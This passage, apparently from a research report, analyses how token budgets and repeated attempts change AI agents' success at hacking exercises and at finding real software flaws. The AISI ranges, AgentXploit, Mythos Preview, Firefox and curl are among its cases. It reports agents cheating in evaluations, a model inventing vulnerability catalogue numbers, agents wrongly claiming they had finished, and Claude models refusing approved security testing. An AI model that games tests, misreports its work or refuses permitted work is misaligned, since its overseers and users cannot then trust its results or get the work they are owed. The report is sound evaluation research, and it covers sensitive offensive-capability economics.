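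The same data give AISI's 80% time horizon at each budget, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, it rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon sevenfold, so each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 57%, and doubling the horizon would take about 2.9 times as many tokens. That is more than the 1.6 to 2 times for the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, which makes sense because succeeding 80% of the time is harder than succeeding once.

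The 14-hour figure is uncertain. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. In May, AISI said it couldn't calculate horizons without limiting models to 2.5 million tokens, because the best models succeeded too often. The July analysis used a penalised fit, a statistical method that discourages extreme estimates, so the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

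The two-hour figure also fits poorly with some other AISI results. In the May tests, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. The July figures appear to come from a trend across several leading models, which may explain part of the difference. The conclusion that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is much more reliable than either number.

The budget also changes how fast AI appears to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore understate the difference between old and new models. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

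### The Last Ones

The capture-the-flag tasks test skills separately, but an attacker has to combine them. The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour cyber range, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and testers record how many the agent completes so they can compare runs that don't reach the end.

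In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit and expected it to do better with more tokens.

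Two months later, McFadyen and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had levelled off before 100 million tokens. They tested a newer version of the model, which partly explains the difference. Of the five models they compared, three were still making progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low average, and Mythos Preview at a high average short of completion. With five runs per model, one more step in a single run adds 0.6 percentage points to the average. They counted a curve as flat only if no run gained a step between 50 and 100 million tokens.

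A strong model's curve can flatten because its completed runs have no steps left. In UK AISI's May results, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, so only the other four could have gone further. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later reported that the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps and completed six or seven attacks in ten. If a model with that average finishes six of ten attempts, the other four stop at about step 23 on average. These runs are stuck well short of the end, and extending them may not help.

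Starting again may work better. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 84%. Even so, AISI wrote in May that performance on its ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. Longer runs of the newer version would show whether the flat curve is a real limit.

The joint results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026, updated in August). The table lists them beside AISI's earlier results. All runs had a limit of 100 million tokens.

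| Model | Results published | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
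| Most capable US models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts and averaged about 15 steps in the other nine, so its overall average is misleading. If its true success rate is one in ten, nine attempts have about a 61% chance of producing at least one complete attack, similar to a single attempt by a model that succeeds six times in ten. Ten attempts are far too few to establish that rate, but an attacker with a weaker model may be able to make up for much of the difference by trying again.

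Running a cheaper, weaker model many times only helps if it sometimes succeeds. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. One Opus run therefore costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, but DeepSeek made less progress on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5. If every run stops at an obstacle the model can't overcome, 70 runs get no further than one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says it can't tell from the curves alone whether a model that stalls this way lacks a particular hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan.

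For a model that sometimes finishes, the cost per complete attack depends heavily on how often it succeeds. At $85 a run, a complete attack would cost $850 if one run in ten succeeded and about $142 if six in ten did.

AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed it with 100 million tokens and got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and AISI reported no other model that had done so by May.

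The AISI blog lists no range results for models released after Kimi K3, and the best models seem to have improved since then. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. This comparison between models doesn't measure the effect of a larger budget.

### How the test conditions affect the curves

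These tests make hacking easier than it would be in practice, partly because the agents learned whether they had completed the task and so knew when to keep trying. AISI collected the hacking data only with this feedback, so the feedback's contribution is unknown. On other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues withheld it from half the runs. When they raised the budget on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, scores rose by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.9 points with feedback and 11.4 without. Hacking challenges may be closer to FrontierMath, since an agent can often recognise a flag when it finds one.

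The testers also knew that every target could be broken into. Each capture-the-flag task contains a flag, and the builders of The Last Ones built in a path to the database. Real software may contain no flaw that the agent can exploit at any budget. In the earlier example, 100 runs with a limit of 25 million tokens used 110 million tokens per success. Another 100 runs that each used the full 25 million tokens on targets with no exploitable flaw would raise that figure to 235 million and halve the success rate.

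Small samples are another problem, especially on the ranges. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts, and about 26% to 88% for six in ten. The gap in ability between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be smaller than the gap in their results. The capture-the-flag results come from many more attempts in total, but only five per task.

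Some successes may reflect cheating rather than hacking skill. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A longer run gives an agent more time to find a shortcut in the test, so cheating could make the return to compute look steeper than it is. The effect on the published curves is unknown.

Other conditions probably made the models look weaker. AISI used a simple scaffold, so McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound. In the joint assessment, however, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that make the US models refuse some requests. Those results show what the models can do, but members of the public using the ordinary versions may not get the same help.

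The most important limitation of these tests is probably the lack of active defenses. According to AISI, its ranges had no people responding to the attack and no defensive software, and agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The agents also began inside the network, so these runs don't measure the effort needed to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but said it couldn't tell from these tests whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

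Detection would reduce the value of long runs more than short ones. Suppose each million tokens of activity carries a 1% chance of being noticed and stopped. An attack would then escape detection 74% of the time if it took 30 million tokens, but only 40% of the time if it took 90 million. The return curve would flatten even if the agent's hacking ability stayed the same. An attacker could respond by using more tokens to plan before each action, since planning doesn't trigger alarms, so the loss depends on how the agent divides its tokens between planning and acting.

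*AgentCyberRange* (2026) describes a separate set of ranges, some of which have defences on the machines. The agents sometimes altered their attack code to get past these defences, but they left warning signals that a defender could have used. They also missed less obvious ways in and struggled with long sequences of steps after the initial break-in. Their results varied widely from run to run. AISI plans to add active monitoring and live incident response to its own ranges.

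## Budget tests on real software

The steady returns that AISI measured on exercises may not carry over to real software, where flaws are accidental rather than designed to be found. Several groups have tested AI agents on real programs, but most compared agents or models under a fixed limit. Only two of the studies below gave agents more time, money or tokens on the same tasks. Both tested agents on finding flaws and measured modest gains. The evidence on writing exploits for known flaws comes from less controlled tests, but suggests that large budgets help more there.

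### Crashing open-source programs

The study of CyberGym tasks by Lu, Chen and colleagues fixed the time limit at two hours per run. The table shows how the four agents did on the same ten programs, with one attempt at each, and how often a crash came from the target flaw.

| Agent | Model | Programs crashed | Target flaw triggered | Total time | Total cost | Cost per target flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
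| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 8 | 1.9 hours | $8.58 | $1.07 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | 5 | 3.6 hours | $21.43 | $4.29 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 5 | 10.8 hours | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | 3 | 13.5 hours | $49.34 | $16.45 |

The agent that spent the most triggered the fewest target flaws. Stuck agents tend to run longer, so high spending is poor evidence of a thorough search, though this result doesn't mean that spending is useless.

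Lu, Chen and colleagues also gave the agents four kinds of help, such as a searchable map of the code or a cheaper model that suggested where to look. They compared 160 pairs of runs by the same agent, one with help and one without. The agent succeeded only with help in 14 pairs and only without it in 21. Both runs succeeded and the one with help cost less in only 39 pairs. EnIGMA with the code map used the most tokens of any combination, an average of 14.5 million per task, and crashed two programs, compared with five without the map. With one run per task, a difference of three programs could be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the extra compute reliably helped.

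The causes of failure suggest why. Most of the causes assigned to the 67 failed runs were problems with reasoning about the flaw or with finding or understanding the relevant code. Problems with the test environment made up another 16%, and misusing tools or failing to build and submit the input correctly made up only 9%. One author assigned these causes by reading the transcripts, so they describe where agents got stuck but don't prove what would have helped them succeed. More time might have helped in some runs. EnIGMA with the code map used 90% of its allowed time on average.

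Lu, Chen and colleagues then built a tool that records what the agent has learned about how input reaches a risky operation and what would make that operation fail. On 20 tasks, the tool cut the cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without lowering the success rate. Some of the original spending had therefore gone into working out facts the agents had already worked out.

### Breaking an application's own rules

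A crash is a fault in any program, but many flaws, called business-logic flaws, only break the rules of one application. For example, an online shop might let one customer read another's order. Nothing crashes, and the request looks like any other.

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 132 flaws from open-source software and removed product names and other identifying details so that agents couldn't recall a published flaw. Each agent attacked a private copy of the application, with the source code in half of the attempts, while a hidden check tested for the target violation. With limits of 20 minutes and $5, six agents found the target flaw in 231 of 1,584 attempts, or 14.6%. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.1% of its attempts. No agent found 69 of the 132 flaws.

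To test whether the limits had caused these failures, Yang and colleagues chose ten of those 69 flaws and allowed 60 minutes and $50 per attempt. They also added two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The providers' safeguards blocked 21 of the 160 planned attempts, including all 20 with GPT-6 Astra. Eight of the remaining 139 attempts succeeded, and together they found three of the ten flaws.

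Five of the eight successes finished within the old limits of 20 minutes and $5, so the larger budget can explain at most three. The other five came from retrying or from using a newer model. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in four of the 19 attempts that its provider did not block. The six original agents, which had all failed on these tasks before, succeeded in four of 120 attempts.

This is a harsh test of larger budgets, because 12 attempts had already failed on each of the ten tasks. In the hypothetical set of tasks used earlier, whose success rates are spread evenly on a log scale, an attempt that follows 12 failures succeeds about 1.3% of the time. The results give little evidence of how much a larger budget would help on the 63 flaws that at least one agent had found, even though many individual attempts at those flaws failed.

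The test also provides more evidence about the effect of time than of money. Yang and colleagues describe two long runs by GPT-5.6 Sol that reached the 60-minute limit after spending $27.62 and $13.18, so the $50 allowance made no difference. Tripling the time did make a difference, but the agent used the extra time to test the wrong ideas. On another task, Kimi K2.6 worked for 159 turns, repeatedly returning to guesses about old flaws and inventing catalogue numbers for them.

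Yang and colleagues sorted all 1,353 failures from the main test into five groups:

| Main reason for failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Did not work out which rule the application should enforce | 34.6% |
| Lost control of the test, for example by repeating useless requests | 24.2% |
| Pursued the wrong kind of flaw | 22.2% |
| Misjudged its own results | 14.4% |
| Did not use evidence it had already seen | 4.5% |

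One task involved a flaw in Gitea, a program for hosting code, that let a user with read-only access obtain an unpublished release. GPT-5.4 reported four other real defects in the program but did not identify this access as a flaw. The benchmark counts such a run as a failure, even though the four defects might have been useful to a real attacker or defender, so it understates how much agents find in total.

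Hiding the product names also made the tasks harder than most real searches, since an attacker usually knows what software they are attacking. When Yang and colleagues restored the names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.3% to 40.8%. General knowledge of a product would still help in a search for unknown flaws, but part of that gain would disappear, because the agents drew on what they remembered about past flaws in about a quarter of the attempts with names.

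### Trying again on Android apps

An operator can also repeat attempts instead of extending them. *MobileCyBench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tested this on 13 Android apps with a two-hour limit per run. Depending on the task, the agent had to attack as a malicious app on the victim's phone or as a remote user with an ordinary account. Hidden checks then determined whether the attack had broken any of the app's security rules.

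The test covered 250 combinations of agent, app, type of attacker and access to source code, and ran each twice. The first attempt succeeded in 63 combinations, or 25.2%. The second succeeded in 14 more, which brought the total to 30.8%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 25.2% chance of success, at least one would have succeeded in 44% of combinations. The correlation between the two attempts was about 0.68, so by the formula for clustered attempts given earlier, they were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

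Repeated successes also tended to involve the same flaw. Both attempts succeeded in 47 combinations. Zhang and colleagues could identify the flaws behind both successes in 44 of these, and the two flaws were identical in 42 of the 44. This repetition may not matter to an attacker who needs any working exploit, but it is of little use to a defender who wants to find every flaw.

All five agents together found 19 distinct flaws, while the best one, OpenCode with GPT-5.6 Sol, found 14. The group made 500 attempts and the single agent only 100, so this isn't a fair comparison between using several agents and repeating one. It does show that other agents can find flaws that one agent misses over repeated attempts.

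Only ten of the 500 runs failed because the agent didn't finish its exploit in time, whereas 317 produced an exploit that broke none of the rules tested. Some of those 317 agents might have done better if they had kept working, but many apparently believed they had finished. The two Claude models also refused to continue in 66 runs, even though their provider had approved the testers for security work, and only 11 of those runs still succeeded.

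### More tokens or a better-organised search

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of token budgets. It tested agents on 72 known flaws in 12 open-source projects for building or running AI agents. Each agent had to find a flaw in the source code and then exploit it on a running copy of the project.

Liang and colleagues compared their system, AgentXploit, with a baseline, OpenAI's general programming agent Codex. AgentXploit divides the work between two agents. One reads the code and keeps a written record of possible attacks and the evidence for them. The other tests those attacks and revises them when they fail. Both systems used the same model, and each condition had three runs per task.

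| System | Token limit per task | Average tokens used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, ordinary limit | 40,000 | 29,500 | 38.4% |
| Codex, limit raised fourfold | 160,000 | 92,000 | 45.8% |
| Codex, limit matched to AgentXploit on each task | 108,000 on average | 76,000 | 46.3% |
| AgentXploit | varies by task | 108,000 | 59.3% |

Raising the limit fourfold increased the tokens Codex used by a factor of 3.1 and its success rate by 7.4 percentage points. That is about 4.5 points per doubling of the tokens used, close to the 3.5 points per doubling on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks between 10 and 50 million tokens. With the matched limit, Codex used fewer tokens than with the fourfold limit and succeeded in 100 out of 216 runs compared with 99, a difference too small to be meaningful.

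When Liang and colleagues raised the token limit, they also told Codex to keep working until it succeeded or used up its budget. This instruction probably produced some of the gain, because 92 of the 133 failed runs under the ordinary limit ended when Codex wrongly concluded that it had finished, and only 29 ran out of tokens. However, Codex needed the larger limit to follow the instruction for long.

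AgentXploit beat Codex by 13 points with a matched limit, which suggests that how a search is organised can matter as much as its size. But Liang and colleagues note that the two systems also differed in their prompts, context handling and stopping rules. The experiment therefore can't show how much the written record contributed.

All of these budgets were also very small, and even the fourfold limit was less than a three-hundredth of the 50 million tokens that AISI allowed on its exercises. If Codex kept gaining 4.5 points per doubling, it would match AgentXploit after about another eightfold increase in tokens, to roughly 740,000 per task. Better organisation clearly saves tokens at this scale, but the test can't show whether it would still raise the success rate when tokens are plentiful.

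### Writing exploits for known flaws

In Liang and colleagues' tests of AgentXploit, finding a flaw was harder than exploiting it. The first agent, which had to find the flaw, identified the right one in 71.8% of runs. The second agent produced a working exploit 88.0% of the time when the researchers described the flaw to it. In one full run over all 72 tasks, the system failed 29 times. It didn't find the flaw in 20 of those tasks, and it found the flaw but couldn't exploit it in the other nine.

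Programs with modern protections are much harder to exploit, and larger budgets appear to help. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan described giving two models a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code, and six scenarios with different protections and goals. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Claude Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits.

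Heelan limited most runs to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5, and made ten runs per agent. Most scenarios took less than an hour. The hardest needed a larger budget, and GPT-5.2 solved it after 50 million tokens and just over three hours. That run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working in parallel, so he puts the true cost nearer $150. Anyone planning an attack would need to budget for the larger figure, since they can't know in advance which run will succeed.

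Heelan found that he could keep solving harder scenarios by spending more, until his budget became the limit. He predicts from this that states and criminal groups will soon be limited by how many tokens they can process over time, rather than by how many hackers they employ. His experiment supports part of this prediction by showing that tens of millions of tokens can be productive on a single exploit. However, he didn't run every scenario at several budgets, so the results don't give a return curve.

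The prediction warrants caution for two further reasons. QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. The prediction also covers breaking into networks and staying there, which the experiment didn't test. Heelan acknowledges that a wrong move inside a real network can end the operation.

Anthropic's trials with Firefox show how much the result can depend on the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way in 29 more attempts.

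If both models made the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded about 90 times as often. An operator using Opus 4.6 would then need about 90 times as many attempts, or six and a half doublings, to get as many exploits. This assumes that the success rate would stay the same as attempts increased. Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice, which is too few to show whether it had a small chance with every flaw or a reasonable chance with only one. If it had a reasonable chance with only one, more attempts would mostly produce further exploits for that same flaw.

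These trials therefore qualify Heelan's prediction. As he says himself, tokens become the limit only once a model is good enough at the task. Opus 4.5 could write exploits for QuickJS for about $30 a run, but the newer Opus 4.6 almost always failed on Firefox. The Firefox test was easier than a real attack, because Anthropic used a program that imitates part of the browser without its extra defences, such as the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser.

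The gap between the models was much smaller when they only had to make programs crash. Anthropic gave each model the same number of runs, one at each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and graded the crashes on five levels of severity. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two mildest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595, roughly twice as many. Mythos Preview also took full control of a program ten times, which neither of the older models did.

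### Why extra search helps some tasks more than others

Heelan says an agent can turn tokens into results if it can explore solutions without human help and has a quick, accurate and automatic way to check them. Writing an exploit on a private copy of the software meets both conditions. Many exploits also consist of several steps, and the agent can test each before moving to the next, so a long run can build on steps that already work.

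Agents searching for crashes can also check their results clearly, but that alone isn't enough. In CyberGym, two of the four agents failed on half of the programs even though they could test their inputs. The agents also had to understand the code well enough to choose useful inputs, and some lost track of what they had learned.

To find a business-logic flaw, the agent also has to work out which rule the application should enforce. A response that shows a customer's order may be correct or a serious breach, depending on who requested it. If the agent doesn't know the rule, it may break it without noticing, or never think to test it. It can then use more tokens to test more guesses and still not know which result matters. Its chance of success per attempt may be close to zero until it identifies the rule.

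The test with restored product names supports this explanation. Not working out the rule caused 34.6% of failures when the names were hidden, but only 4.9% when they were visible. Losing control of the test then became the most common problem. The comparison is imperfect because the first figure covers all 132 flaws and the second only 20. Some agents may also have remembered the flaw itself rather than the rule.

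The Android tests show how much such checks can depend on the application. Zhang and colleagues wrote 414 checks for the rules of particular apps and 81 general checks for problems such as crashes and leaked secrets. The general checks applied to all 80 successful runs by malicious apps but detected none. Every successful run broke an app-specific rule. Preparing the rules and checks took about 30 hours of human work per app.

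The time allowed may explain part of the contrast between finding flaws and writing exploits. Heelan's hardest exploit took just over three hours, while Yang and colleagues stopped their longest runs after one hour. Longer searches for business-logic flaws might succeed more often, especially with newer models.

A defender may also be able to supply the missing check. The people who build an application usually know what each user should be allowed to do, and they could write those rules down for an agent to test. An outside attacker would often have to guess them. Yang et al. and Zhang et al. both hid their checks from the agents, so their results don't show how much giving agents the checks would improve the return on a defender's compute.

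## Reports from large searches of deployed software

The agents in the tests above searched for flaws that the researchers already knew about. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in deployed software, so a search of it can't produce a success rate. At best, a report gives the number of runs, their cost, the number of flaws found and who confirmed them. Most of the reports below leave out at least one of these.

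### A hundred runs on Linux in 2025

An early search, described in Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), began as a test of how often OpenAI's o3 model would find a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. Each run gave o3 ksmbd's source code in a single request without tools, so o3 couldn't test its ideas.

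Heelan first gave o3 only the code for the command that contained the flaw, about 3,300 lines or 27,000 tokens. In 100 runs, o3 found the flaw eight times and made 28 false reports. If each run has an 8% chance of success, the chance of finding the flaw at least once is 57% in ten runs and 88% in 25.

Heelan then supplied the code for all the commands at once, about 12,000 lines or 100,000 tokens. o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. The input tokens needed for each success rose from about 340,000 to 10 million, although one success is too few for a reliable ratio. In this wider search, o3 also found a flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, in code that the narrower search had left out. The kernel's developers have since fixed it.

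Heelan checked the reports himself and put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He didn't publish the cost. He had chosen a promising part of the kernel and told o3 which type of flaw to look for, so his results don't show what it would take to search all of Linux.

### Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview

Eleven months later, Anthropic described searches of entire projects. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code and a running copy, cut off from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. The researchers then assigned each agent a different file, starting with the most promising, so that the agents wouldn't all find the same flaw. Another agent filtered out reports that were wrong or unimportant.

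On OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, about 1,000 runs cost under $20,000. They produced several dozen findings besides the most serious one, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine over the network. On FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video, several hundred runs cost roughly $10,000. They found a 16-year-old flaw and several others that Carlini and colleagues consider important, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by April 2026. The 16-year-old flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

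After several hours of scanning hundreds of files in the FreeBSD operating system, Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that lets an attacker take full control of a file server without logging in. The usual protections happened not to apply to that code.

Linux held up better against remote attack. In several thousand scans, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network but couldn't exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of protection. It did combine two to four flaws at a time into exploits that let an ordinary user take over the machine, and Anthropic has nearly a dozen examples. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many scans searched for flaws and how many attempted exploits, so the result doesn't show that the model would also fail with a larger budget.

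Most of these findings were memory errors, which are easy to confirm. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects them while the program runs, and Carlini and colleagues had seen no false positives from it in FFmpeg. They can't use this near-perfect check for logic flaws.

A flaw's severity is harder to establish. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. From this, Anthropic estimates that its unreviewed findings include more than a thousand critical flaws. That estimate is uncertain because Anthropic sent the contractors its most serious reports, not a random sample. Outside confirmation was also limited at the time, since developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws.

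### What the OpenBSD flaw really cost

The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) instead divide the cost of the whole search by its "several dozen" findings, which they take to mean 24 to 48, so their cost per finding is a range.

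| What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|
| An average run | under $20 |
| The run that found the 27-year-old flaw | under $50 |
| One finding of any kind, if there were 48 | under $417 |
| One finding of any kind, if there were 24 | under $833 |
| The whole search | under $20,000 |

The relevant price depends on the operator's goal. For a defender who wants to fix as many flaws as possible, it is the price per finding. An attacker who only needs a way to crash OpenBSD machines has to pay for the whole search. With $2,000, that attacker could have afforded about 100 runs, which would have had a 10% chance of including the successful one if the runs were in random order. Starting with the most promising files may have improved the odds, but Anthropic didn't publish when in the sequence the successful run occurred.

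Even $20,000 is an unreliable estimate of the cost of finding such a flaw again. If every run had the same chance of finding it, one success in 1,000 runs would be consistent with a true rate from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the expected cost would be between about $3,600 and $800,000.

The runs had different chances of finding this flaw because each agent focused on a different file. An agent working on an unrelated file had little chance of finding it, while a second agent on the right file might have found it easily. Most of the $20,000 therefore went to covering the code rather than to repeated attempts at a hard problem. If that is typical, the cost of a search depends heavily on the amount of code, and narrowing down the location of a flaw saves most of the money.

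### Firefox

Two searches of the Firefox browser have a stronger check because its developer, Mozilla, decided which reports counted as vulnerabilities and how severe they were. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity.

Pesoli and colleagues conclude that Mozilla accepted 19.6% of the 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues write that Mozilla's developers confirmed all 112 as real bugs, including the 90 that weren't accepted. A real bug may have no effect on security, but someone still has to examine it to find out.

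Mozilla later reported 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had identified for Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. This search found about 12 times as many flaws as the earlier one, and the high-severity share was about the same, at 66% compared with 64%.

More compute may explain part of the increase, but the two searches also differed in other ways. For the later search, Mozilla used a newer model and built the agents into its existing system for fuzzing Firefox. That system generated test cases, ran many searches in parallel and removed duplicates. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the search with Opus 4.6, and Pesoli and colleagues don't give the cost of the later one, so outsiders can't tell whether flaws became cheaper to find.

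### One flaw in curl, then many more

Billions of devices use curl, a program that transfers data over networks. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), written by curl's lead developer in May 2026, describes a scan of 178,000 lines of curl's code, run by someone with access to Mythos. The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 other bugs, with hardly any false positives.

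Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, because he saw no sign that it found flaws better than earlier AI tools. Those tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that these fixes made the comparison uneven, because the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find.

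A scan that finds only one flaw does not show that few remain. In late June, curl's developers fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release, a record according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026). AISLE, a company that searches code with its own AI platform, had found six of them. Mythos had earlier found only one flaw in curl, which AISLE considered unsurprising for such a closely studied program, according to SecurityWeek. But the 25-year-old bug fixed in June must have been in the code when Mythos scanned it.

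The next curl release fixed nine more vulnerabilities. In autumn, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced another 22 fixes for 14 October, including one for a high-severity flaw. Since 2021, curl had published only two flaws with that rating. The three releases together fix 49 vulnerabilities, probably including the one from the Mythos scan.

These numbers don't show that Mythos is worse than other tools, because many people searched curl over those months, while the Mythos result came from one initial scan of unknown cost. Stenberg hasn't explained how researchers found the 22 flaws, and some may be in code written after May. The maintainers also accepted no vulnerability reports in July, so some later fixes may come from reports that piled up over the summer.

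The curl record shows that a single scan reveals little about the bugs that remain. Stenberg wrote in May that new bugs were slowly becoming harder to find, which is what the theory of repeated attempts predicts for a fixed amount of effort. The number of fixes can still rise if enough people join the search or their tools improve.

### Cheaper searches by research groups

Some researchers report much lower costs. *Revelio* (2026) describes an AI system that looks for memory errors in large codebases. Its search of production software for unknown flaws cost $300 in total and led to seven assigned or requested CVE identifiers, which label entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. That is about $43 per identifier, or roughly a tenth of the lowest estimate for a finding in OpenBSD.

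The cost includes every model call, and the researchers checked their experiments' costs against the providers' bills. The yield is less certain, because a request for an identifier does not confirm that a flaw exists. The targets also differed, so the gap may reflect easier code as well as a more efficient method.

*OpenAnt* (2026) describes a tool that breaks a codebase into pieces and analyses them with a language model. Before the analysis, a conventional program filters out code that seems irrelevant to security, which reduces the cost by more than 96%. Analysing OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, cost $442.66. If that saving applies to OpenSSL, the search would have cost over $11,000 without the filter. The saving is worthwhile only if the filter rarely discards code that contains a flaw.

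### What a single total leaves out

Successful searches are more likely to be published than unsuccessful ones. If ten teams each spend $20,000 searching a different program, and only one finds a serious flaw and writes about it, readers will see a flaw that cost $20,000 to find, even though the teams spent $200,000 in total. Nobody outside the companies running these searches knows how many found nothing worth announcing.

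Individual stories have the same problem. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. This shows that such a result is possible, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many nights produced nothing.

The companies that publish such results often have a commercial interest in them, as Anthropic sells access to its models and AISLE sells its platform. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from more than 50,000 sources and points out that many reports on AI hacking ability come from the organisations that build the systems. Even accurate figures can mislead, because the company chooses which searches to describe. Stenberg's account is valuable partly because he published a result that made a famous model look ordinary.

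Differences between targets make comparisons harder still. Experts and fuzzers had examined curl for years, and Stenberg expects that any project that has never used AI tools will find a huge number of flaws when it first does. A flaw's age is a poor guide to how hard it was to find. Pesoli and colleagues point out that an old flaw may sit in code that never runs, and that others may have known about it without telling the developers.

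The published costs also omit most of the human work. Pesoli and colleagues illustrate this by assuming that an expert takes half an hour to two hours to check each report and costs $100 to $250 an hour. Checking the 112 Firefox reports from Opus 4.6 would then cost $5,600 to $56,000, possibly more than the whole OpenBSD search. They want future publications to include the number and cost of failed runs, the time until the first useful finding and the hours that experts spent checking.

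The most serious gap in the evidence on returns to compute is that a total gives only one point on a curve. Suppose the OpenBSD search produced 36 findings, at an average cost of $556 each. If findings rise in proportion to the number of runs, another 1,000 runs would produce 36 more at the same average cost. If the curve is log-linear from the first run, those additional runs would produce only three or four more findings, at about $5,500 each. The published total is consistent with both curves.

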